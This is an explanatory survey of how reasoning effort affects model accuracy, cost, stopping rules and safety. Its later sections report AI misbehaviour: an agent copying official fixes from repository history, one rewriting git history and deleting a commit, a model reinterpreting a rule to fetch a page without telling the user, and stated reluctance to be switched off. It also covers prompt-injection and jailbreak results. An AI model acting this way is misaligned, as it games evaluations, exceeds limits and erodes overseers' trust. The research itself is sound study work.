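With more attempts, the chance of finding a proof that the checker accepts approaches 1, as long as the model has some chance of writing one. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 4,600. The checker may reject or run out of time on some valid proofs, but Stroebl and colleagues point out that this mostly means the model needs more attempts. Unit tests do not offer the same guarantee as a proof checker because, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024)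 notes, they treat a program as a black box and check it less thoroughly.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement that the checker receives. If someone translates a conjecture into formal language and leaves out a condition, the checker can accept a valid proof of a different theorem. If the assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. The danger grows if the model writes a new translation with each attempt, because each one is another chance to mistranslate the conjecture, and mistranslations that make the theorem easier are more likely to lead to an accepted proof. Settling on one statement before the search starts, and having a person check it, removes this source of false positives.

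## Choosing an effort setting and deciding when to stop

A user who has an exact check for correct answers can keep generating attempts until one passes. Most requests to a language model have no such check, so the user has to decide in advance how much computation to use. Providers offer this choice as an effort setting, with levels such as none, low, medium, high, extra high and max.

### What the setting changes

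The effort setting changes how much a model reasons before each reply, not the model itself. In an agent, where a model works through a task in many calls and uses tools, the setting also changes how much the model plans and how many tools it uses, according to Anthropic's documentation, cited in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026).

Providers present effort levels as an ordered scale but build them in different ways, and they disclose only some of the details. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its instructions. Software enforces Qwen3's thinking budget by interrupting its reasoning. Training penalised Kimi K3 for exceeding a token budget on each problem, and penalised Inkling for every token at a rate that depended on the effort level. "High" can therefore mean very different amounts of reasoning in two models.

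Training with a penalty per token should in theory make higher effort settings at least as accurate as lower ones. Suppose a model learns to maximise $Q(n) - cn$, where $Q(n)$ is its accuracy when it uses $n$ tokens and $c$ is the penalty per token, and a higher setting means a lower $c$. When $c$ falls, the best $n$ can only stay the same or grow, and the model would use the extra tokens only if they raised $Q$. A perfectly trained model would therefore never become less accurate on average at a higher setting on the tasks it trained on. If accuracy does fall, the cause must be imperfect training, unfamiliar tasks, outside limits on time or money, or chance.

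### Eight models on four benchmarks

Sun and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 at three to five effort settings each. They gave the models 30 AIME problems ten times and 198 GPQA Diamond questions four times. They also ran the models as agents on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro, but only once per setting because of the cost. For the same reason, they left out the max setting for the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5.

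On the mathematics and science questions, accuracy mostly rose with effort and then levelled off. GPT-5.6-sol, for example, scored 96.7% on AIME at low effort and 99.7% at both high and extra high. The results on Terminal-Bench were less regular:

| Tasks solved (%) | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 | – |
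| GPT-5.6-terra | 60.7 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 | – |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 70.8 | 75.3 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 | – | – | 71.9 | – | 71.9 |
| Inkling | 42.7 | 31.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 | – | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5 | – | 80.9 | – | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2 | 56.2 | – | 64.0 | – | 69.7 |

Three models did worse at low effort than with reasoning turned off, and one of them, Inkling, did worse at every effort setting. Turning reasoning off does not necessarily reduce total computation, though, because an agent may take more steps. On a set of tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and running it without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

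The declines at maximum effort are three tasks for GPT-5.6-sol and seven for Kimi K3. Terminal-Bench stops a run when it reaches its time limit. Sun and colleagues extended the limits for models they ran on slower services, with Kimi K3 getting five times the usual limit, but they kept each model's limits the same at every effort setting. A run at maximum effort is therefore more likely to run out of time, which may explain some of the losses.

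### Tasks lost and gained

When GPT-5.6-sol's effort rose from high to extra high, it failed eight tasks that it had solved at high and solved five others that it had failed, a net loss of three. All eight models failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. A model can also start failing some questions when its total improves. Inkling solved 16 more GPQA questions at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low.

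These losses do not show that more effort made any particular task harder for the model. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task, there is a 16% chance that it will solve the task on one run and fail it on the next, even at the same setting. If GPT-5.6-sol had the same 84% chance of success on every Terminal-Bench task at both settings, about 24 of the 89 results would change between runs. It probably solves most of the tasks more reliably than that, which would mean fewer changes, so 13 is unremarkable. A split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur by chance more than half the time.

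To see whether the losses persisted with repeated runs, Sun and colleagues analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer software tasks with four runs per setting. They counted a task as solved if any of the four runs passed, so a model lost a task only if it failed all four. All five models still lost at least one task with each increase in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 between high and extra high effort.

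The stricter criterion does not rule out chance either. A model with a 30% chance per run at both settings will solve a task at least once in four runs 76% of the time, so it has an 18% chance of solving the task at one setting and failing all four runs at the next. Sun and colleagues say the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, although they don't publish the calculation, and they do not call them systematic decreases.

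A higher effort setting usually improves the odds of success, but it can still fail on a task that a lower setting has solved. The cause of such a failure hardly matters to someone who runs the task only once.

### The price of unnecessary effort

The evidence on cost is clearer. Sun and colleagues compared the cost of tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, so low effort would have been enough. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol cost 2.51 times as much at extra high effort as at low, and Claude Sonnet 5 cost 3.04 times as much. On the software repairs, GPT-5.6-sol cost 4.54 times as much and GPT-5.6-luna 5.34 times. The largest multiple for any model and benchmark was 42.

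Reasoning tokens account for only part of the added cost of higher effort. GPT-5.6-sol made 14.7 calls per software repair at low effort and 28.4 at extra high. An agent reprocesses its whole history at each call, so the input charge alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task.

An easy software repair by GPT-5.6-sol at extra high effort costs $1.24, or $4.62 including the user's waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. The second figure assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting.

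Agents used part of the extra effort to check their work. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both settings, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. Extra checking can still miss a serious mistake. In a task about cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked more at max effort than at its lower setting, but it rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a commit that the test required. The run at the lower setting passed.

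### Finding the answer instead of working it out

Higher effort also made agents more likely to look for an existing solution. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are problems that developers of real software projects have already fixed, and the repository's history can contain their fix. GPT-5.6-sol read the developers' fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high effort.

In one task, with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-sol wrote a correct repair in 15 calls for $0.19. At extra high effort, it did the same work, then searched the history, found the official fix and copied it over its own file. Before submitting, it confirmed that the two files matched byte for byte. That run took 27 calls and cost $1.00.

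Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find the answer online on 9.1% of the tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra high. These are the success rates at each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, before and after the correction:

| | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
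| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

Averaged over the eight models, the gain from higher effort falls from 26 percentage points to 8. Much of the apparent improvement in problem-solving probably came from access to the answer. With 44 tasks, the change for any one model is uncertain. The benchmark also counts a correct repair as a failure if it cost more than $5, which penalizes high effort in both versions.

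### Escalation after a failed check

The models could not reliably tell from a task's description how much effort it needed. When Sun and colleagues let them choose their own settings, the results were not consistently better than with settings assigned at random. It worked better to start at the lowest reasoning setting, check the result, and make a fresh attempt at the highest setting only if the check failed.

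This procedure, which they call naïve laddering, reduces the cost if the cheap attempt succeeds often enough. Let $a$ be the success rate at low effort, and let $c_L$ and $c_H$ be the costs of a low-effort and a high-effort attempt. If a high-effort attempt costs the same on every task, escalation costs $c_L + (1-a)c_H$ on average, which is less than $c_H$ when

$$a > \frac{c_L}{c_H}$$

If a low-effort attempt costs a quarter as much as a high-effort one, trying low effort first and retrying failures at high effort saves money only if more than a quarter of the low-effort attempts succeed. The success rate actually has to be higher than that, because the tasks that fail at low effort tend to be the expensive ones.

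Compared with always using the highest setting, escalation reduced the median cost by 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected software repairs. On Terminal-Bench, escalation raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, but raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost by 88.3%.

Escalation could not have lowered the success rate in these tests. Sun and colleagues calculated the results from runs they had already made, using the benchmarks' own scoring as the check, so a task counted as solved if either the low or the high attempt had solved it. Some of the improvement comes simply from having a second attempt. On DeepSWE, they also worked out what would happen if both attempts used the same setting:

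| Success rate and cost per task | Low, then low | Low, then extra high | Extra high twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Two attempts at extra high effort solve the most tasks. Escalation comes fairly close for much less money.

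With an imperfect judge, escalation can do worse than starting at the top setting, because a wrong answer that passes the check never gets a second attempt. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time at low effort and 70% at high effort, independently of each other. With a perfect check, escalation succeeds 79% of the time. If the check also accepts a fifth of the wrong answers, that drops to 69%, slightly below the 70% from using high effort alone. If the high setting solves every problem the low one does, escalation can at best match it, and does worse when the check accepts wrong answers to problems the high setting would have solved.

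### Rising, flat and falling curves in other tests

The effect of effort can depend on how a question is worded. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.4 shuffled statements about who stands in front of whom and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. With up to 1,024 people, accuracy was 77.1% without reasoning, 97.7% at low effort, 99.4% at medium and 99.9% at high.

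With 2,048 people, accuracy rose from 67.0% without reasoning to 94.0% at high effort. The researchers then rewrote statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" as "Bob is behind Amy", which does not change the answer. On this version, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.4 scored 67.5% without reasoning, 53.0% at low effort and 65.0% at high effort, which used an average of 16,641 tokens. High effort therefore improved accuracy over no reasoning only with the original wording.

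*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that higher effort helped one and hurt another. The benchmark simulates physical devices, such as pendulums and mirrors, and shows the model seven pictures taken from inside. The model has to work out which controls someone outside operated at each of six steps, and an answer counts only if all six are right. From low to high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%.

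Gemini's right answers fell from 31 to 16 out of 200 questions, which is unlikely to be chance. Even if Gemini had answered completely different questions correctly at the two settings, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 4% of the time.

But the token limit, rather than longer reasoning itself, may have lowered the scores at high effort. Gemini could write at most 6,144 tokens, and Sol 8,192, before the software prompted it to finish with a short low-effort reply. At high effort, a model is more likely to reach the limit partway through its reasoning. In a separate run at medium effort, Gemini scored 21.5%, better than at either low or high, so its score may rise and then fall as effort increases, rather than falling throughout.

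Lin and colleagues suggest that a model working at higher effort notices more details in the pictures, which it may then misread. At higher effort, Sol's score rose from four to ten out of ten on the driven pendulums but fell from seven to five on a device that shows stress in transparent material.

Errors in the answer key can also distort an effort curve. If more reasoning moves a model from the official but wrong answer to the right one, its score falls. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) rescored the same model outputs after two rounds of corrections to a test of word meanings, and GPT-5.5's score rose from 85.4% to 95.6%. Differences of a few points between effort settings mean little on a test with that many faulty labels.

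### Stopping as a decision problem

An effort setting applies to the whole task, but software can also decide during a reasoning trace whether to continue. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's current answer is right and $c$ the cost of one more step, measured in the same units as a right answer. As before, $r$ and $d$ are the chances that the step corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. Looking one step ahead, it pays to stop when

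$$(1-p)\,r \le p\,d + c, \quad\text{or}\quad p \ge \frac{r-c}{r+d}$$

With $r = 0.2$, $d = 0.05$ and no cost per step, the threshold is 80%, the same break-even point as for repeated revision. A cost of 0.01 per step lowers the threshold to 76%.

Looking only one step ahead can stop a model too early. Suppose the model is halfway through a calculation and has a 30% chance of being right if it answers at any of the next nine steps, but a 90% chance after the tenth. At a cost of 0.02 per step, finishing is worth 0.7 and stopping now is worth 0.3. The one-step rule would still stop immediately, because the next step alone brings no gain. The full problem compares stopping with the best that the model can expect from any later point:

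$$V(s) = \max\{\,p(s),\ \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - c\,\}$$

Here $s$ is the trace so far and $s'$ is the trace after another step. Software could calculate the best stopping point if it had these probabilities for each trace, but in practice it has to estimate them from signs such as the model's confidence.

### Confidence, stable answers and learned rules

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) compared several signs that a model can stop reasoning. DEER interrupts the model to get a trial answer and ends the reasoning if the model's confidence in it is high enough. Answer Convergence stops when consecutive trial answers agree. Dynasor combines agreement with a test of certainty.

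PUMA uses a small trained model to tell reasoning steps that make progress from steps that repeat earlier ones. It requests a trial answer only when this detector flags a step as repetitive. It stops the reasoning if two such answers agree, the reasoning model is over 98% confident in the first, and that confidence drops by no more than 0.03 from the first to the second. If the reasoning keeps repeating itself late in a long trace without passing this test, PUMA stops at a lower level of confidence.

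The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks, followed by the share of tokens saved. A negative saving means the method used more tokens than full reasoning, because trial answers also use tokens.

| | DeepSeek-R1 7B | Nemotron 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| Answer Convergence | 35.1%, 82% | 21.9%, 84% | 23.2%, 91% |
| Dynasor | 45.9%, 37% | 58.3%, −5% | 79.7%, 3% |
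| DEER | 57.9%, 22% | 61.2%, −31% | 81.3%, 22% |
| PUMA | 60.2%, 36% | 64.7%, 20% | 82.5%, 28% |

Stopping based only on a stable answer worked very badly, because early in a trace a model can repeat a wrong guess before it has done the reasoning that would change it. Confidence was a better signal, but using it sometimes increased token use. On GPQA, DEER made the Nemotron model use about four times as many tokens as full reasoning. PUMA had the best balance, but it combines a learned detector with both other signals, so the comparison does not show how much the detector contributes.

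PUMA's higher accuracy is weak evidence that it prevents harmful overthinking. For the DeepSeek model, the average gain of 2.2 points comes entirely from the two AIME tests, where PUMA solved four more problems out of 60. On OlympiadBench, PUMA lowered the accuracy of all three models by 0.9 to 2.7 points.

### How much a better stopping rule could save

Guan and colleagues used tests of six models to calculate the fewest tokens that three kinds of stopping rule would need to match the accuracy of full reasoning, if the rules could use the answer key to make every choice. A rule that decides before the model starts whether it should reason at all would need 71.4% of the tokens used in full reasoning. A rule that sets a token limit for each question would need 35.0%, and one that chooses a stopping point for each reasoning trace would need 14.2%. The researchers also tested one published method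 of each kind, and all three did worse than these limits.

The limits are optimistic because picking the best point of each trace in hindsight favours answers that were right by luck. The same bias inflates the share of tokens that come after the best point, which was 74.7% with four answers per point and 64.3% with 16. If the trend continued with more answers, the share would settle at a little over half. Min and colleagues found a similar share, 41% to 52% in five models, when they counted the tokens written after a model first reached its final answer.

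Models could stop much earlier without losing accuracy, but stopping earlier might not prevent many errors. Guan and colleagues found that most late steps left accuracy unchanged. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, those with a larger share of tokens after the best point tended to lose slightly less accuracy (a correlation of −0.33).

Suppose a model writes 100 traces. In 70, it finds the right answer early and keeps it. In five, it finds the right answer early but later loses it. In ten, it finds the right answer only in the second half, and in 15 it never does. Full reasoning scores 80%. A cautious rule that stops early only in the 70 traces that keep the right answer saves a lot of tokens, but the score stays at 80% because the five losses still happen. Cutting every trace in half prevents those losses but also removes the ten late corrections, so the score falls to 75%.

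### Training models to write less

Models trained to reason more briefly show the same separation between savings and accuracy. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on AIME 2024, counting a problem as solved if any of three attempts was right.

| | Problems solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.0% | 14,195 |
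| LC-R1 | 36.0% | 7,972 |
| ThinkPrune | 46.0% | 6,236 |
| AdaptThink | 44.7% | 5,806 |
| When2Think | 56.0% | 10,236 |
| DeepScaleR | 58.0% | 8,473 |

ThinkPrune removed more than half the tokens without changing the score, as we would expect if the removed text was mostly redundant. LC-R1 removed fewer tokens, and the score fell by ten points.

When2Think, the researchers' own method, tries to shorten reasoning mainly on easy problems. It gives a right answer a bonus in training that shrinks with length by the factor

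$$\lambda = e^{-\alpha T/\tau}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the trace, $\tau$ the average number that an earlier version of the model used on the same problem, and $\alpha$ about 0.9 times that version's success rate. For a trace of average length, the model keeps 41% of the bonus on a problem that the earlier version always solved, and 91% on one that it solved one time in ten. A right answer given without any reasoning earns the full bonus.

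When2Think improved on the original model by ten points with 28% fewer tokens. But DeepScaleR, which was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, solved slightly more with even fewer tokens. On GSM-Plus, a set of school arithmetic problems, When2Think raised the original model's score from 79.4% to 85.7% but also raised its tokens per answer from 590 to 1,052. Its gains therefore seem to come from learning to solve more problems, and only partly, if at all, from learning when to stop.

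## Whether more computation makes behaviour safer

A model can also use its reasoning to consider whether it should do what a user asks. Many developers expect this to make models safer, on an argument with four premises:

1. Reasoning lets a model recall its rules and apply them to the request.
2. Longer reasoning does this better.
3. The benefit holds when someone is trying to make the model misbehave.
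4. A safety test at one reasoning budget is valid at other budgets.

These can fail separately. A model might apply its rules well, for example, and still gain nothing from a larger budget.

### Recalling rules and following them

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues for having models reason about written rules. Earlier safety training mostly showed models good and bad answers and left them to infer the rules. OpenAI instead taught its o-series models the text of its safety policies. It put the relevant policy in the prompt and had a model write reasoning that referred to it. It removed the policy from the prompt before training on the result, so the model learned to recall the policy unprompted. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning with a judge that could see the policies.

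The reasoning model o1 resisted more harmful requests than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless ones. Both measures matter, because a model can give fewer harmful answers simply by refusing more of everything. But o1 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training.

xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when its prompt included the refusal policy, and that it reasoned explicitly about the policy. Here xAI changed the prompt, not the amount of reasoning.

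Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, ran a cleaner test by switching thinking on and off in the same models. They gave Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B about 2,500 harmful requests and 2,900 harmless ones, and generated 32 responses to each request in each condition. The majority verdict was the same with and without thinking for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the kind of request. No model improved on both kinds of request. Thinking made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more and tended to make the other three comply more.

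The decision to refuse or answer seems to form very early. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. Given one request the model later refused and one it answered, the classifier told them apart 84% to 95% of the time. An early decision is not a failure in itself, since many requests are clear enough to need no thought.

They also cut thinking traces at several points and generated eight responses from each cut. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight, then

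$$4q(1-q)$$

is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. Its average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace. For comparison, a split of 95 to 5 at every cut would give 0.19.

The traces often look more deliberative than they are. Between 15% and 34% of them swung at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect on the response. The rest nearly always moved the response in the direction the text had swung, so these models do really deliberate, though rarely.

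Starting the models' reasoning with a short reminder to think about safety did not make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as the table shows.

| | Complied with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

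The compliance rates are high partly because the researchers chose difficult requests. Every model became more cautious about everything. Training on a thousand examples of reasoning from written policies did no better. It made Qwen3-8B refuse more and GPT-OSS-20B comply more. This training was on a far smaller scale than OpenAI's, and all four models are small or mid-sized, so o1 may still have learned something that they did not.

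A model can also recall a rule in its reasoning and still break it. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studied two small models that had been fine-tuned to reason. It found that about 40% of their responses with a thinking trace were harmful, and that in 67% of those the trace explicitly mentioned safety or ethics. Responses without a trace were much less often harmful, but this doesn't show that thinking caused the harm. The models determined when to think, and may have thought mostly on requests they were going to answer anyway. After further training with a safety penalty, the smaller model thought before every response, and the harmful share of its responses with a trace fell from 42% to 10%.

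Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar case in a much stronger model. A near-final version had instructions not to fetch web pages with command-line tools. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the rule, objected that one reading of it would be absurd and settled on a narrower one. It then fetched the page without telling the user. Here the model used the extra reasoning to excuse what it did. Anthropic saw attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

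*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trains weaker models on the safety reasoning of stronger ones. It offers another explanation for such lapses, attributing the unsafe behaviour to the base model underneath the safety training.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

A larger token budget makes little difference to how often models refuse plain harmful requests. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025; not the Wu team that studied sums with different numbers of steps) tested open-weight models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every budget, and the other models' rates also changed little. The researchers suggest this is because many of the requests are ambiguous. Refusal rates would also stay flat if the models decided early, as those measured by Ri and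 his co-authors did. When Ri's team forced its models to think past their natural stopping point, the extra thinking rarely changed the outcome.

Longer reasoning helps more when the model has to work out that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used requests whose purpose becomes clear only after the model has connected information from different parts of a long text. Raising gpt-oss-120b's effort setting made it safer at every text length, especially for longer texts. At low effort, most of its unsafe answers occurred because it connected the information but failed to recognise the result as harmful. The paper suggests that connecting information and recognising harm compete for a limited reasoning budget. The model still gave some unsafe answers at high effort.

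This fits the pattern on other tasks. A model can use reasoning to draw a conclusion from information it has, but not to settle what a vague policy means.

### Robustness to attack

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer. Most of their tests used artificial but clear rules. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore text from an attacker. In many tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though the researchers had not trained them against these attacks.

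Some attacks, however, became more successful as reasoning first increased, apparently because a model needs a certain amount of reasoning to carry out what the attacker wants. They became less successful only as reasoning increased further, so safety against these attacks was lowest at a moderate reasoning budget.

There was little sign that more reasoning helped on questions about real misuse, where even human raters often disagreed about whether an answer broke the policy. Attackers could usually find a version of the request that the policy arguably allowed. Zaremba and his co-authors compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law more reliably with more time but cannot fix a law full of loopholes. They attribute these results to the unclear policies and a mismatch with the scoring, not to a failure of robustness.

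Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. If every attempt at a level had the same chance of success, that chance fell from about 9% to 4%. The testers broke the model at every level, but each average comes from only 20 successful attacks, so the similar results at the middle three levels may be a coincidence.

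Wu, Xiang and colleagues found similar gains in open-weight models when they scored only the final answer. As the budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%, and from resisting about 60% of attempts to extract a secret to resisting about 80%. The prompts told the models to ignore such instructions, which gave them a clear rule to apply.

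According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra inference computation adds more robustness to models that start out more robust. The paper's hypothesis is that reasoning helps a model follow its security rules only if the model can make sense of the attacked input, which is easier when the parts of that input resemble its training data. If so, training on attacked examples would make later reasoning more useful, and developers could not expect a large amount of computation to make up for poor defences.

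Results for more recent models are mixed. For the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic measured how often agents obeyed malicious instructions in material they read, such as web pages. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards.

| | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, thinking on | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, thinking off | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
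| Sonnet 5, thinking on | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Sonnet 5, thinking off | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |
| Opus 5, thinking on | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Opus 5, thinking off | 0.41% | 0.39% | 4.30% |

Thinking made Opus 4.8 safer in coding and less safe in web browsing. In coding, at least one attack succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios with thinking and 38 without. In browsing, at least one succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios with thinking and 60 without. Both differences are probably real. An automated attacker produced the coding attacks and professional testers produced the browsing attacks, which may explain part of the contrast. For Opus 5, thinking made almost no difference.

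Changing the model and adding safeguards both mattered far more than turning thinking on or off. With thinking on, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut successful browser attacks from 31.5% to 3.70%. Adding software that scans incoming material and blocks dangerous actions cut them to 0.08% for Opus 4.8 and to zero for Opus 5, whether or not the model was thinking.

### When an attacker can read the reasoning

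The trend reverses if an attacker can read the reasoning trace and anything unsafe in it counts as a failure. Wu, Xiang and colleagues rescored their models this way. For one 14-billion-parameter model, robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. Robustness on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

They explain the decline with a simple calculation. If every token has at least a chance $p$ of being unsafe, whatever came before it, the chance that a trace of $L$ tokens contains something unsafe is at least

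$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

Apart from chance, this score can only stay flat or get worse as traces get longer, because a trace that contains unsafe text counts as a failure even if the model goes on to reject the idea and gives a safe answer. The same models' final answers became more robust or stayed the same, so the reversal comes from a different definition of failure and not from worse decisions.

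The researchers stress that whether this matters in practice depends on what the attacker wants. If the trace repeats a password and the attacker can read it, the password has leaked. An attacker who wants the model to send an email gains little from a trace that only discusses sending it. Hiding the trace is an incomplete defence. Some models use tools while they reason, so they can act before giving a final answer, and attackers may be able to get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

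### Tests at a single budget

Developers run safety tests at different computation settings, and one developer may use several. For Opus 5, Anthropic tested social bias with thinking off and compared the model with its rivals on planted instructions with thinking on. For refusals of malicious computer tasks, it averaged the results from both settings. These scores are not necessarily interchangeable, because the results for Opus 4.8 show that the computation budget can affect safety. Comparing thinking on with thinking off is also weak evidence of how medium and maximum effort differ.

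Other behaviour also changes with effort. GPT-5.6-sol looked up existing solutions to its software tasks far more often at extra high effort than at low effort. Some outside pilot users of Opus 5 told Anthropic that it performed worse at higher effort levels, and Anthropic's staff noticed it repeatedly reconsidering answers it had already checked, but these are informal reports rather than measurements.

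In addition to counting, grading and logic tasks, Gema and colleagues gave models 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about their own traits that could matter for safety, such as willingness to accept correction. In one question, developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, and the model must choose whether it is okay with that.

The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be switched off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning lengthened. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. Most results on the other question sets were flat or noisy. Several models gave less desirable answers about accepting correction once reasoning was switched on, but more reasoning made little further difference.

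The researchers focused on the switch-off questions because their trends were clear. With 15 sets and nine models, there are up to 135 curves, and some would slope downwards by chance. The finding for Sonnet 4 is therefore a good reason to test that model again, but weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

It is also unclear whether these answers predict how the model would behave. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to reply that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop existing, but doubted whether the feeling was genuine or simulated. The short reply could be a stock denial learned in training, which longer reasoning overrides. Or the longer reasoning could be writing that elaborates on a theme the question suggested. Neither explanation establishes whether the model would resist being switched off in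 the middle of a task.

A model's statements don't always predict its actions. The small fine-tuned models wrote about ethics and then gave harmful answers, and a model that admits to mixed feelings about being replaced might still cooperate every time. Gema and his co-authors measured only the choice between written options. Their result shows that a model's stated attitudes can change with its reasoning budget, which undermines a questionnaire given at only one budget. To test whether a model's actions also change, researchers could give it a realistic task, let it discover that someone is about to shut it down, and count how often it interferes at each budget.

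### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Sonnet 4's answers to such questions also vary a great deal at the same setting. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, give an example in which it answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample. They ask whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, and they split a model's error into two parts to find out:

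$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance, because its average answer is 10.

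Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error incoherence". They measured it in Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and safety questions like those Gema and colleagues used. They usually generated at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated this share from probabilities instead of squared distances.

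Models were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were clearly more incoherent than shorter ones, on both science questions and software repairs, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

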